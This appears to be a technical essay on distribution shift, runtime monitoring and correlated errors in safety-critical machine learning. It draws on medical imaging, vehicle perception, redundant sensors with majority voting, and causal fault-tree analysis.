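Medical imaging researchers adopted this approach early, because hospitals differ in their scanners, their patients and the habits of the doctors who label the scans. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, added a node Z for the patient's real anatomy, which nobody observes directly. The image X is an imperfect measurement of Z. They then named five shifts, each a change in one factor:

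| Shift | Factor that changes | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Population | P(Z) | Patients' ages or diets |
| Prevalence | P(Y) | Share of patients with the disease |
| Manifestation | P(Z \| Y) | How the disease alters the anatomy |
| Acquisition | P(X \| Z) | Scanner or imaging protocol |
| Annotation | P(Y \| X) | Labelling policy or experience of the annotators |

Which rows apply to a task depends on the direction of the arrow between image and label. Castro and colleagues find the direction by asking whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. A radiologist's outline of a tumour on a scan would change, so the image causes the label, and the possible shifts are in population and annotation. A biopsy result would not change, so the shifts to look for are in prevalence and manifestation. The scanner can change in either case.

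Several factors can change at once. In one of their examples, developers train a model on brain scans of mostly older patients from a high-resolution research scanner with a 3-tesla magnet, then deploy it in hospitals with ordinary 1.5-tesla machines. The hospital images look different because of the scanners, and they also show different brains because the patients are younger.

The remedy depends on which factor changed. If the new prevalence is known, developers can reweight the training examples to match it. If the scanners differ, the images need processing to make them more alike. A change in the population may need no correction if the training data included patients like the new ones. If hospitals apply different labelling policies, someone may have to relabel the data. Castro and colleagues see no way to correct for a change in how a disease manifests unless developers make strong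 assumptions about that change.

The way people select cases can also shift the data, even if the world has not changed. Dermatologists send a mole for biopsy only if it looks suspicious, so a training set of biopsied moles does not represent moles in general. Dropping noisy scans from a study produces much the same mismatch as changing the scanner.

More recent writers do not always distinguish these factors. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, a 2026 review, classifies differences in scanners, protocols and patient populations as covariate shift, in which the relation between image and diagnosis stays stable. That assumption is reasonable when patients' ages change but riskier when scanners change, because the same shade of grey can indicate different tissue on two machines.

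*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) describes a method meant to identify the type of shift from unlabelled images. The method compares new scans with a reference set, using both the diagnostic model's outputs and general features of the images. If either differs, it estimates the new prevalence of the disease and resamples the reference set to match. If the images no longer differ, it attributes the shift to prevalence. If a difference remains, the images themselves have changed, and a further comparison of the model's outputs shows whether prevalence has changed as well.

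They tested the procedure on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, creating shifts by resampling the data. On average, it correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts with 500 test images, and 89% of scanner or site changes with test sets of about that size or somewhat larger. Neither comparing the model's outputs nor comparing image features was sufficient alone. On 250 mammogram exams, comparing outputs detected only 25% of scanner changes, while most comparisons of image features detected at least 80%.

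Roschewitz and colleagues warn that recalibrating a model for a new prevalence when the scanner has changed instead may make its probabilities much less accurate. However, their procedure cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population, because both alter the images. No method that uses only unlabelled images can detect a pure change in labelling practice, because such a change does not affect the images.

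### Tracing a shift to its source

Dozens of processing steps may separate a real-world event from a model's prediction, and a shift in the output could have begun at any of them. Leest and colleagues propose drawing the whole chain as a causal map and searching it in stages. Their example is a company that tries to keep customers from leaving. One model predicts who is likely to leave, staff decide whom to contact, and another model ranks the offers to send. One week, the rankings look different from the week before.

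The engineers begin with a view of the whole system that shows only each subsystem's final output, such as the customer data, the predictions and the decisions. They use it to work out which team should investigate. They then open a view of that team's subsystem, which shows its intermediate steps and the settings that govern them, such as the version of a model or the age of a data table. If they trace the problem to the point where raw data enter the system, they turn to a view of the environment, which shows real-world causes such as the customers' ages or the quality of the service. An increase in young customers, for example, could explain a change in activity without any fault in the software.

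Within each view, an algorithm can look for the changed mechanism by combining some mechanisms from this week with the rest from last week, calculating the result, and repeating this for other combinations. Suppose the detector has both snowier weather and a worn lens, and its miss rate has risen from 5.5% to 10.2%. Either change alone adds 2.0 percentage points to the old rate. Whichever is added second adds 2.7 points, because a worn lens causes more misses in snow. Leest and colleagues suggest using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over all possible orders. Here they assign about 2.3 points to each factor.

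Shapley values always add up to the whole change, unlike the shares of blame in the earlier example with dim roads. But they do not measure how much a repair would help. Replacing the lens in the snowier region would lower the miss rate by 2.7 points, more than the 2.3 points assigned to the lens.

The search sometimes ends without an answer. For example, the algorithm may trace the shift to customer activity when none of the known causes of activity has changed. Leest and colleagues classify this case as "Cannot Determine", because the cause could be an undetected fault inside the system or something missing from the map, such as a new product feature. The engineer who has records of luminance but not weather has the same problem. In other cases, the scores may be spread over many variables, or they may identify a component but not which part of it failed, and people have to investigate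 by hand.

Leest and colleagues propose causal system maps but have not evaluated them. They leave simulated experiments, case studies in working companies and a comparison of attribution algorithms to future research. They also assume that engineers can trace a single record from the raw data to the final decision, which they describe as an open problem. This tracing might be easier in a car than in a large company, since one manufacturer can log the whole path from camera to brakes. But the car's map would need nodes for the contents of images, which are harder to summarise than customers' ages.

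### A shift detector in a vehicle platoon

A moving vehicle can't wait for this kind of search. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) connected a shift detector to a Bayesian network, a graph with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable, so that a simulated vehicle could react immediately. The vehicle drives in a platoon, a line of automated vehicles that follow a human-driven leader at short distances. A neural network reads the speed-limit signs.

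The shift detector, SafeML, compares each image with the training images of the sign that the neural network reported. It measures how far apart their pixel values are in the red, green and blue channels and calculates a p-value for each channel by repeated resampling. By the paper's formula, SafeML flags the image as unreliable if any of the three p-values is 0.01 or less. The Bayesian network combines this flag with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors to calculate the probabilities of six states. These range from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure", and in that last state the vehicle should switch to a simpler fallback mode.

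Arshadizadeh and colleagues trained the sign reader on a public collection of more than 50,000 images of German traffic signs and ran the shift detector mainly on test images that it had misread. In the two misread images they analysed in detail, all three channels fell below the threshold. They then compared the Bayesian network's results with and without SafeML, keeping the distances between vehicles constant. Without it, "fully safe" was the most probable state whenever the vehicle was no faster than the limit it had read, even if the reading was wrong. With it, a flag made "critical ML failure" the most probable state in all eight flagged cases. Four of the ten cases with SafeML show the pattern:

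| Actual limit | Limit as read | Vehicle's speed | Flagged | Fully safe | Critical ML failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 km/h | 120 km/h | 40 km/h | Yes | 2.4% | 54.1% |
| 80 km/h | 80 km/h | 40 km/h | Yes | 2.4% | 54.1% |
| 70 km/h | 70 km/h | 40 km/h | No | 42.5% | 4.1% |
| 60 km/h | 60 km/h | 90 km/h | No | 10.2% | 4.0% |

The vehicle in the top row misread the sign and the one below it read the sign correctly, yet both have a 54.1% probability of critical failure. The Bayesian network cannot distinguish the two cases because it receives the same flag in both and the vehicle is under the limit either way. Arshadizadeh and colleagues accept such false alarms because they consider the fallback mode safe and not disruptive to driving. Whether the false alarms are acceptable depends on how often they happen, since platoons save fuel and road space by keeping vehicles close together,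 and frequent fallbacks would lose much of this benefit. The paper's ten cases were selected, so they cannot show how frequent false alarms are.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about distribution shift than its design suggests. The misread images came from the same collection as the training images, and the researchers treated them as possible examples of unfamiliar input because the network had misread them. One was dark and partly covered, which fits that description. But a single photograph usually has a narrower range of pixel values than thousands of photographs pooled together, so SafeML may have flagged some images because of this difference rather than anything unusual about the sign. A stronger test would run SafeML on a large random sample of correctly read and misread signs and count the flags in each group.

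### Shifted inputs and errors

A detected shift is evidence that the inputs have changed. To treat it as evidence of errors, engineers need to know how the two are related for their component. Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians, and a monitor flags 80% of the images with a miss and 20% of the others. After a flag, the probability of a miss is

0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%

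A miss is more than three times as likely after a flag, which may be a good reason to slow down, but the detector is still right in about five of every six flagged images. Engineers can calculate this figure only if they know how often the monitor flags correct and incorrect outputs, which they usually learn from labelled images.

Some shifts even reduce errors. If the car moves to a region with 90% sun, 5% rain and 5% snow, a monitor with enough data should detect the change easily, but the overall miss rate falls from 5.5% to 4.3%. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises earlier monitoring methods for raising false alarms in such cases. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) avoids them by defining a shift as harmful only if the model's risk, averaged over time, exceeds its normal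 level by more than a set tolerance. With a normal miss rate of 5.5% and a tolerance of one percentage point, the move to a snowy region would count as harmful, but the move to a sunny one would not.

Errors also occur without any shift. The detector misses 3.8% of objects in sunshine, however familiar the scene. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) notes that the leading vision models of its time still made errors on test data assumed to come from the same distribution as their training data. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a traffic-sign reader built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its operational design domain, and the reader may not have learned a rare European sign because few training images showed it. But it may also have failed to learn a sign because of how it was trained, and then an ordinary image produces an error. A monitor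 that only measures how unusual an image is would probably not flag that one.

For these reasons, the monitor that best recognises unfamiliar inputs is not always the best at catching errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) found this in experiments on standard image datasets. It proposes judging monitors by the errors they catch, which researchers can do with most of the same data.

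Monitoring inputs is still useful because a moving car or aircraft has no correct answers to check its outputs against. Neural networks tend to perform worse on data unlike their training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns aircraft that use cameras to land, notes that EASA, the European aviation regulator, has stressed the need for this kind of monitoring. An input monitor can give early warning, but it is a mistake to count its alarms as failures or a lack of alarms as proof of safety.

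Newer monitors are designed to respond only to harmful shifts. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes one for models that make predictions from tables of data. It briefly retrains the last part of the model to reverse its predictions on the new data while staying correct on a small set of old, labelled cases. If the new data resemble the old, reversing the predictions also damages performance on the labelled cases. If the new data are different and the model is unsure about them, it can do both, which triggers the alarm. In tests on 14 datasets, the method matched or outperformed 15 others on harmful shifts and raised fewer false alarms on harmless ones.

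The evidence that the monitor separates harmful from harmless shifts is experimental, because its mathematical guarantees do not establish this in general. One guarantee limits the probability of a false alarm when the inputs have not shifted. For example, the limit is 6% if the alarm level is 5% and engineers calibrate the monitor on 99 batches of old data. This guarantee does not limit the probability of an alarm on a harmless shift. The theorem about detecting harmful shifts applies only to extreme ones, and its condition did not hold on any of the ten datasets where Nguyen and colleagues checked it.

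### Re-creating a shift on labelled data

If correct answers for the new data will not arrive for weeks, engineers can test the model on old data that already has correct answers. They alter the old data to match what has changed, run the model and count its errors. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for models that use customer records. The tests are counterfactual because they use the records as they would have looked if the current changes had already happened.

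The same shift can have different sources. In the paper's main example, a music-streaming service predicts which subscribers will leave, and recorded listening activity falls. The population may have changed, with people listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or there may be a fault in the data pipeline, where a program has failed to match some users to their listening records and entered zeros. In that case, those users are as likely to stay as before.

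Standard ways of estimating performance without labels assume one source or the other. Importance weighting gives more weight to old records that resemble the new ones, which is right if the population has changed. Optimal transport pairs new records with old ones and carries over the old outcomes, which is right if only the recording has changed. Leest and colleagues measured how far each estimate was from the model's true F1 score:

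| What actually changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording of the data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well when its assumption is correct. When the assumption is wrong, or when both sources of shift are present, engineers would do better to assume that performance has not changed than to use the method.

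The new method re-creates both. Engineers first identify faults from the pipeline's records, such as a log of failed matches, and introduce the same faults into the old data at the same rate. They then reweight the old data to match the current population, using only variables that the faults have not affected. For the detector with a worn lens in a snowier region, engineers could likewise blur the stored images as the lens does, then halve the weight of the sunny images, keep the weight of the rainy ones the same and count each snowy one four times. The result should be close to 10.2% if the artificial blur is realistic.

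They can also rerun the test without one of the faults to estimate how much repairing it would help. Shapley values do not provide this estimate.

Leest and colleagues tested the method on twelve public datasets and on three other cases about subscriptions, taxi trips and loans, with faults they introduced themselves. It usually estimated current performance better than the alternatives. When data were missing in the subscription case, for example, the average error in the estimated F1 score was 0.068, compared with 0.112 for assuming no change and 0.099 for importance weighting. For loans, assuming no change was sometimes more accurate. In every reported comparison, estimates of the gain from a repair had a lower average error when they accounted for the current population.

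In a simulated twelve-week run with five faults, the size of a shift was a poor guide to its importance. In week 6, the system failed to match a large share of users to their profiles, but fixing this would have helped little. Correcting a changed table of payment types would have helped most. In week 9, the best repair was to correct the currency units, yet a test that ignored the change in population predicted that this would make the model slightly worse. In week 12, updating an old table of listening activity would have lowered the F1 score.

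The method also failed badly once, in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled and performance dropped sharply but the estimate did not. The drop was unrelated to the five faults, and Leest and colleagues did not establish its cause. Reweighting assumes that people with similar values of the unaffected variables still behave alike, so it cannot reproduce a change in behaviour that those variables do not reflect. The main experiments also assumed that engineers had correctly identified every fault, which favoured the method. When four faults occurred together and engineers had identified only some of them, the estimates became less accurate. All the data were in tables, and nobody has yet tried the method on camera images from a moving car.

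## Redundant sensors and shared causes of error

Monitoring and retesting leave some errors in every detector, so engineers often add another detector that uses a different sensor. Suppose a camera-based detector misses 1% of objects, and so does one based on lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one detector does not make a miss by the other more likely, multiplying the two rates shows that both miss only 0.01% of objects, or one in 10,000. Anything that makes objects harder for both detectors to find breaks this assumption.

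### Two detectors in the same fog

Suppose 10% of objects are in fog. Each detector misses 9% of the objects in fog and 0.1% of the rest, which comes to 0.99% overall. Suppose also that, in fog and in clear air taken separately, the misses are independent. Then

P(both miss) = 0.1 × 0.09² + 0.9 × 0.001² ≈ 0.081%

Multiplying the two detectors' overall miss rates gives 0.0099² ≈ 0.0098%, or 98 objects per million missed by both. Both detectors miss 811 per million, about eight times as many.

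Fog is a common cause of misses by the camera and lidar detectors, although neither detector affects the other. Given a camera miss, the probability of fog rises from 10% to 91%, so the probability that the lidar also misses rises from 1% to 8%.

Adding a third detector of the same kind would reduce joint misses from 811 to 73 per million, though the figure would be only one if the detectors' misses were independent. Clearing the fog would reduce joint misses to one per million with just the original two detectors. It would also cut each detector's own miss rate about tenfold.

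Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a general formula for two components with error rates p₁ and p₂:

P(both err) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. In the fog example ρ is only about 0.07, but that is enough for an eightfold increase because p₁p₂ is so small. The separate error rates only loosely limit how often components err together. For example, components with error rates of 10% and 5% err together 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, but could do so up to 5% of the time.

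### Measured overlap between cameras and lidar

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the same street scenes and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. Their results give the following miss rates:

| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
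|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 29.4% | 37.1% |
| Within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| Beyond 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

The rates are high partly because the test included distant and hidden objects, and because a detection counted only if its box overlapped enough with the labelled one. Distance is an obvious common cause of misses, but the detectors also shared more misses than expected within each range of distances, so there are probably other common causes. Cao and colleagues could not examine the effects of light or weather because they had no record of the conditions for each object.

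Within 10 metres, both detectors missed the same object 1.8 times as often as independence would predict. This ratio is smaller than in the fog example, but high error rates limit how large it can get. The correlation between misses at that range was about 0.16. If two detectors that each missed 1% of objects had the same correlation, they would jointly miss 17 times as many as independence predicts. Better detectors may not have this correlation, but a modest ratio between weak detectors is little evidence that the ratio would also be modest for strong ones.

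### Shared training data, labels and software

Two networks can also make the same mistakes because they learned from the same examples. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters. The correlation between their errors was 0.71 with the same training data and 0.58 with separate data. Changing the architecture or the starting values made almost no difference.

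Separate data helped less than these correlations suggest, because the networks trained that way were also less accurate, at 89.7% instead of 91.2%. By the formula above, two networks both misread the same letter about 6.5% of the time, with or without separate data. The correlation fell further, to an average of about 0.25, when five networks were each given an image of the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle. Recognizing handwriting is much simpler than interpreting traffic, and different angles are only a rough substitute for different sensors.

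Labels can be a shared cause of error even for a camera and a lidar. Developers often draw the boxes that mark objects' positions using lidar scans, which record different parts of a scene at slightly different moments. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that boxes in widely used public datasets are misplaced by up to 2.5 metres, with the largest errors for fast-moving objects. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) identifies misaligned and unsynchronised sensors as another source of drifting labels. A camera network and a lidar network trained on such boxes could both learn to report a vehicle in the same wrong place, and a test that used the same labels would score both as correct.

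It is sometimes unclear whether detectors make the same errors because they share training data or because the scene is difficult. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compares pedestrian detectors all trained on the CityPersons dataset. Hiding part of the lower body raised their miss rates by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 5 for part of the head. A parked car that hides a pedestrian's legs could therefore cause several of these detectors to miss the pedestrian at once. Retraining each one on separate data would help only if this shared weakness comes from what CityPersons contains, rather than from the difficulty of recognising a half-hidden person.

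Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often than chance in nearly all pairs, and that more accurate models have more correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the wrong models usually agreed on the same wrong answer. Choosing models from different developers may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to judge claims from models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to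 8.9%.

Other shared causes of error lie in the equipment between the sensors and the brakes. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software faults that freeze or delay sensor data before the car combines it, and calibration faults that shift the sensors' measurements relative to each other while each sensor still appears to work normally. Using sensors that work on different physical principles does not protect against either kind of fault.

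### How fault trees treat dependence

Engineers have long used fault trees to calculate how redundancy reduces risk. A tree's lowest events, which engineers do not break down further, are its basic events. If two basic events have probabilities a and b, the usual calculation is

AND: a · b
OR: 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Both rules assume that the basic events are independent. Engineers can put a common cause such as fog under both sensors, but then they have to calculate the result with and without fog and average the two, instead of multiplying the branches. This becomes difficult with many common causes that each have several levels.

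Gansch and colleagues built a fault tree for their constructed example of two sensors. Sensor 1 has trouble if an object is small (20% of objects) *or* largely hidden (10%). Sensor 2 has trouble if traffic is dense (40%) *and* the object is distant (30%). The calculation is

Sensor 1: 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%
Sensor 2: 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%
Both: 0.28 × 0.12 ≈ 3.4%

The published results imply that the system fails in about 0.35% of cases where these conditions occur together, or 1.2 times per 10,000 objects.

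The tree does not show that dense traffic hides objects. Gansch and colleagues add arrows in their causal network from traffic density and object size to occlusion, which is how much of the object is hidden. A small object is largely hidden 27% of the time in dense traffic but 5% in light traffic. Traffic density therefore affects both sensors, Sensor 2 directly and Sensor 1 through occlusion.

Traffic density is a common cause of misses by both sensors, but it only slightly increases how often both miss the same object. According to the network's tables, Sensor 1 misses 1.5% of objects, Sensor 2 misses 1.2%, and both miss 1.93 per 10,000, only about 6% more than independence predicts. A common cause creates strong dependence only if it strongly affects both sensors, and traffic density strongly affects only Sensor 2. Going from light to dense traffic raises Sensor 2's miss rate from 0.3%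 to 2.5%, but Sensor 1's only from 1.4% to 1.6%.

### Why the importance of occlusion changes

Even a weak dependence can change which trigger looks most important. Safety engineers often rank the events in a fault tree by their *Birnbaum importance*. For independent events, this is the probability of failure when the event occurs minus the probability when it does not. The table gives this difference as additional failures per 10,000 objects.

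| Trigger | Fault tree | Network, trigger observed | Network, trigger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small object | 3.78 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Largely hidden object | 3.36 | 4.39 | about 2.2 |
| Dense traffic | 2.94 | 3.35 | 3.35 |
| Distant object | 3.92 | 3.52 | 3.52 |

Occlusion ranks third in the fault tree but first in the network, which Gansch and colleagues attribute to confounding by traffic density. Objects that are largely hidden tend to be in dense traffic, where Sensor 2 also performs worse, so the 4.39 includes failures that occlusion did not cause.

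The last column, calculated from their tables, removes this effect by setting occlusion while leaving the traffic unchanged. Occlusion then ranks last. The other three figures stay the same because nothing in the network causes those triggers. An engineer who adopted the network but kept the traditional formula would have moved occlusion to the top of the list for the wrong reason.

### Relative causal effect and interventional risk reduction worth

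Gansch and colleagues therefore calculate importance from interventions. Let Y be a missed object and x_ref a reference condition, such as light traffic. The *relative causal effect* (RCE) compares a condition with the reference:

RCE = P(Y | do(X = x)) / P(Y | do(X = x_ref))

The *interventional risk reduction worth* (IRRW) compares the present risk with the risk if the reference condition always applied:

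IRRW = P(Y) / P(Y | do(X = x_ref))

In the network, the system misses 3.87 objects per 10,000 in dense traffic, 0.40 in light traffic and 1.86 overall. Dense traffic therefore has an RCE of 3.87 / 0.40 ≈ 9.6, and traffic density has an IRRW of 1.86 / 0.40 ≈ 4.6.

| Condition | Reference | RCE | IRRW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small object | Normal size | 2.66 | 1.14 |
| Largely hidden object | Not hidden | 3.95 | 1.97 |
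| Dense traffic | Light traffic | 9.64 | 4.64 |
| Distant object | Close object | 5.36 | 2.31 |

Engineers can use the RCE to find conditions that are dangerous when they occur, however rare. The IRRW also depends on how common the conditions are, so it better shows where a remedy would prevent the most failures. If a condition multiplied the risk by 100 but affected one object in 100,000, its RCE would be 100 and its IRRW only 1.001.

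The IRRW for size also depends on the choice of reference. It is only 1.14 when the reference makes every object normal-sized, partly because this also shrinks the large objects, which are easier to detect. It rises to 1.50 if the comparison removes only the small objects.

The same measures work for pairs of conditions. An object is about 32 times as likely to be missed with heavy occlusion in dense traffic as with no occlusion in light traffic. Heavy occlusion in light traffic multiplies the risk by 3.95, dense traffic without occlusion multiplies it by 8.13, and 3.95 × 8.13 ≈ 32. The effects multiply because occlusion affects Sensor 1, dense traffic affects Sensor 2, and the system usually fails only when both sensors do. When two conditions affect the same sensor, the other sensor can still detect the object. For example, small size and occlusion both affect Sensor 1, and a small, largely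 hidden object is only 9.7 times as likely to be missed as a fully visible one of normal size.

### Following one cause along two paths

Developers could reduce the effect of dense traffic by improving Sensor 2 or by making Sensor 1 better at recognising hidden objects. To compare these options, Gansch and colleagues calculate *path-specific effects*, setting the traffic to dense for one causal path and light for the other. They can calculate this from the network's tables even though no real street could have both kinds of traffic at once.

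| Traffic as it affects Sensor 1 | Traffic as it affects Sensor 2 | Missed objects per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Light | 0.40 |
| Dense | Light | 0.48 |
| Light | Dense | 3.27 |
| Dense | Dense | 3.87 |

Dense traffic adds 3.47 missed objects per 10,000. Its effect through Sensor 2 alone accounts for 2.86 of these, or 82%, and its effect through occlusion and Sensor 1 accounts for about 2%. The remaining 15% or so occurs only when dense traffic affects both sensors at once.

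If developers made Sensor 2 as good in dense traffic as in light traffic, the rate would fall from 3.87 to 0.48. That would remove 98% of the increase, so the 82% is not the share they could prevent. Making dense traffic hide no more objects than light traffic would remove about 17%. The 98% and 17% overlap, as the shares of blame for the dim roads did.

The calculation from recorded data works here because the two paths separate at the first arrow and no hidden common cause is involved. Gansch and colleagues have not yet tested the approach on a real system. Their network has no node for shared training data or labels, so the sensors' misses are independent in the network once the traffic, size, distance and occlusion are known.

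### Three sensors and a vote

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes how BMW assessed its first car that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. The car allows this in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The published examples use simplified designs and illustrative numbers. In one example, a camera, a radar and a lidar each feed a separate channel that can request emergency braking, and the car brakes if at least two channels request it. A single faulty channel therefore cannot trigger or prevent braking on its own. In effect, the car brakes at the middle of the three distances at which the channels would request braking.

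Suppose testers record 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, in which the channels miss zero, one and two pedestrians. To allow for the small number of misses, Werling and colleagues add one miss to each count and two to the number of encounters, which gives p₁ = 1/1,002, p₂ = 2/1,002 and p₃ = 3/1,002. If the channels are independent, the probability that at least two of them miss is

P(vote fails) = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 in 100,000

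Testing the whole system without using its structure would require about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate. That is about 100 times as much data as testing the channels separately requires.

The reduction in testing grows as the target gets stricter. For a vehicle that partly blocks the lane, the framework allows the car to fail in five of 10 million encounters. Demonstrating that directly would take about two million trials without a failure. With three equally reliable and independent channels, each could fail once in about 2,450 encounters. Showing that would take about 2,450 trials without a failure, roughly 800 times fewer.

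### What the saving assumes

The thousand encounters contain only three misses, too few to show whether the channels are independent. If the misses coincided as often as is possible at the estimated rates, the vote would fail in 0.3% of encounters, about 270 times the calculated rate. If a common cause had the same relative effect as the fog in the first example, the vote would fail about eight times as often as calculated. Direct testing could demonstrate that weaker result with about 11,000 encounters, so the reduction in testing would be elevenfold instead of hundredfold.

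Gottschalk and colleagues calculated this limit for two redundant networks. When both networks are very reliable, their joint error rate is close to ρ · p, where ρ is the correlation between their errors and p is the error rate of each network. A correlation of just 0.01 therefore limits the reduction in test data to about 100-fold, compared with about 28,700-fold for independent networks in their most favourable case. They also found that showing the correlation is low enough by counting joint failures takes roughly as much data as testing the whole system directly, so engineers need to look for the causes of error that the channels share.

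As a first approximation, the framework assumes that the three sensor channels make errors independently. Developers then train the channels on separate datasets and check the shared training tools for errors. They also look for conditions that affect several channels. For example, radar and lidar can both have difficulty telling a stationary object from the background, so developers estimate each channel's performance on stationary objects. If a factor weakly affects several channels, they keep it in the causal network because it may still matter for the overall risk.

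If engineers identify a common cause of complete misses, they have to split the test data by that cause, so redundancy saves less testing. Suppose no channel fails in 1,000 encounters, 100 of them in fog. Without splitting the data, the estimated probability that the vote fails is about 3 in a million. With separate estimates for fog and clear air, it is about 32 in a million, because 100 encounters are too few to establish a low miss rate in fog. Testers can reduce this increase by staging more encounters in fog.

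Modelling common causes can also reveal a danger that the vote does not address. In the framework's example of a partly blocked lane, engineers simulated 100,000 encounters and estimated a rate of severe or fatal injuries more than seven times that of human drivers. The main reason was the car's speed. At higher speeds, all three channels detected the obstacle at a shorter distance, and the car needed more room to stop. The engineers therefore limited how much faster the car could drive than the traffic in the next lane.

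The final estimate still assumes that the channels' complete failures are independent once engineers have accounted for the causes they know about. The framework includes statistical tools for correlated measurement errors, but Werling and colleagues acknowledge that complete failures are usually too rare for engineers to estimate how dependent they are. The experiments with handwritten letters give some reason for caution. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were about them, a rough measure of difficulty. Even when the networks were trained on separate data, their errors remained correlated in every group, with a coefficient of at least 0.25.

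## Which evidence tests which causal link

Engineers can rarely observe joint failures, or most other rare events in a safety argument, often enough to count them. They therefore combine evidence such as test scores, records of how often a monitor caught an error, and documentation of the training data. Each is evidence about particular arrows in the causal graph; SMIRK's image tests, for example, provide evidence about its detector's errors but not about its braking.

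### The safety contract

Burton expresses what the evidence has to support as a safety contract:

For every input i: if A(i), then G(i, M(i))

A(i) means that input i satisfies the assumptions about the conditions of use. M(i) is the ML system's output after post-processing. G(i, M(i)) means that this output meets the system's guarantees. For SMIRK, the simulated braking system, the assumptions include clear weather and an upright pedestrian, and one guarantee could be that the system recognises anyone within 50 metres.

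The contract applies only where its assumptions hold, so it does not protect a person lying on the road, whom SMIRK's specification leaves out. Engineers need a separate argument that the assumptions are valid and stay valid, and Burton does not develop one.

No detector of pedestrians meets its guarantees for every input, and nobody could check every input anyway. Burton therefore replaces the contract with a probabilistic condition:

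P(G | A) = Σ P(i) over inputs satisfying A and G / Σ P(i) over inputs satisfying A ≥ AC

P(i) is the probability of input i in the operational design domain, and AC is the acceptance criterion. An AC of 99.999% allows one failure per 100,000 inputs.

For public roads, P(i) is unknown. Testers can only count failures in a sample, which gives the measured failure rate:

λ = tested inputs that satisfy A and violate G / tested inputs that satisfy A

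They accept the component if 1 − λ ≥ AC.

### Why equal weighting matters

The measured failure rate weights every test input equally, whereas the probabilistic condition weights inputs by how often they occur. The two agree only if the test set has the same mix of inputs as occurs on the road.

The detector described earlier misses 3.8% of objects in sun, 7.3% in rain and 10.35% in snow. If the limit is 7%, it should pass with 60% sun, 30% rain and 10% snow, because it misses 5.5% of objects in that mix. But a test set with equal numbers of objects in each kind of weather gives λ ≈ 7.15%, so the detector fails. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. In the region with 40% snow, the detector misses 7.5% of objects and should fail, but a test set with the old mix of weather would still give 5.5%, so it would pass.

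Engineers who know the real share of each kind of weather can correct the mismatch by weighting the test results by those shares. *CUBICS* (2026) similarly estimates a component's performance separately for each situation. Weighting can't correct for a situation missing from the test set, because there are no results to weight.

What counts as one input also matters. If each frame is an input, λ is the same whether the misses are scattered or consecutive, although long runs of misses are far more dangerous. The guarantee in Burton's pedestrian example therefore concerns sequences of images. In any sequence of N images, the system must detect each pedestrian within the critical range often and accurately enough to avoid a collision.

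### Failure rates and tests of model properties

Burton distinguishes four kinds of evidence. One is a directly measured failure rate, which covers the whole path from the ML system's input to its output, including the checks on the model's output. Engineers can measure it without knowing what happens in between, so they can't tell from the rate whether a good result came from a good model, good checks or an easy set of test images.

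Failures cluster around triggering conditions, some of them rare, so even a large sample may miss them. Burton asks for test inputs that both represent the input space and can expose failures. These aims conflict because every difficult case that testers add makes the sample less like ordinary driving. Testers can satisfy both by keeping the added cases separate, or by recording which ones they added and giving them less weight.

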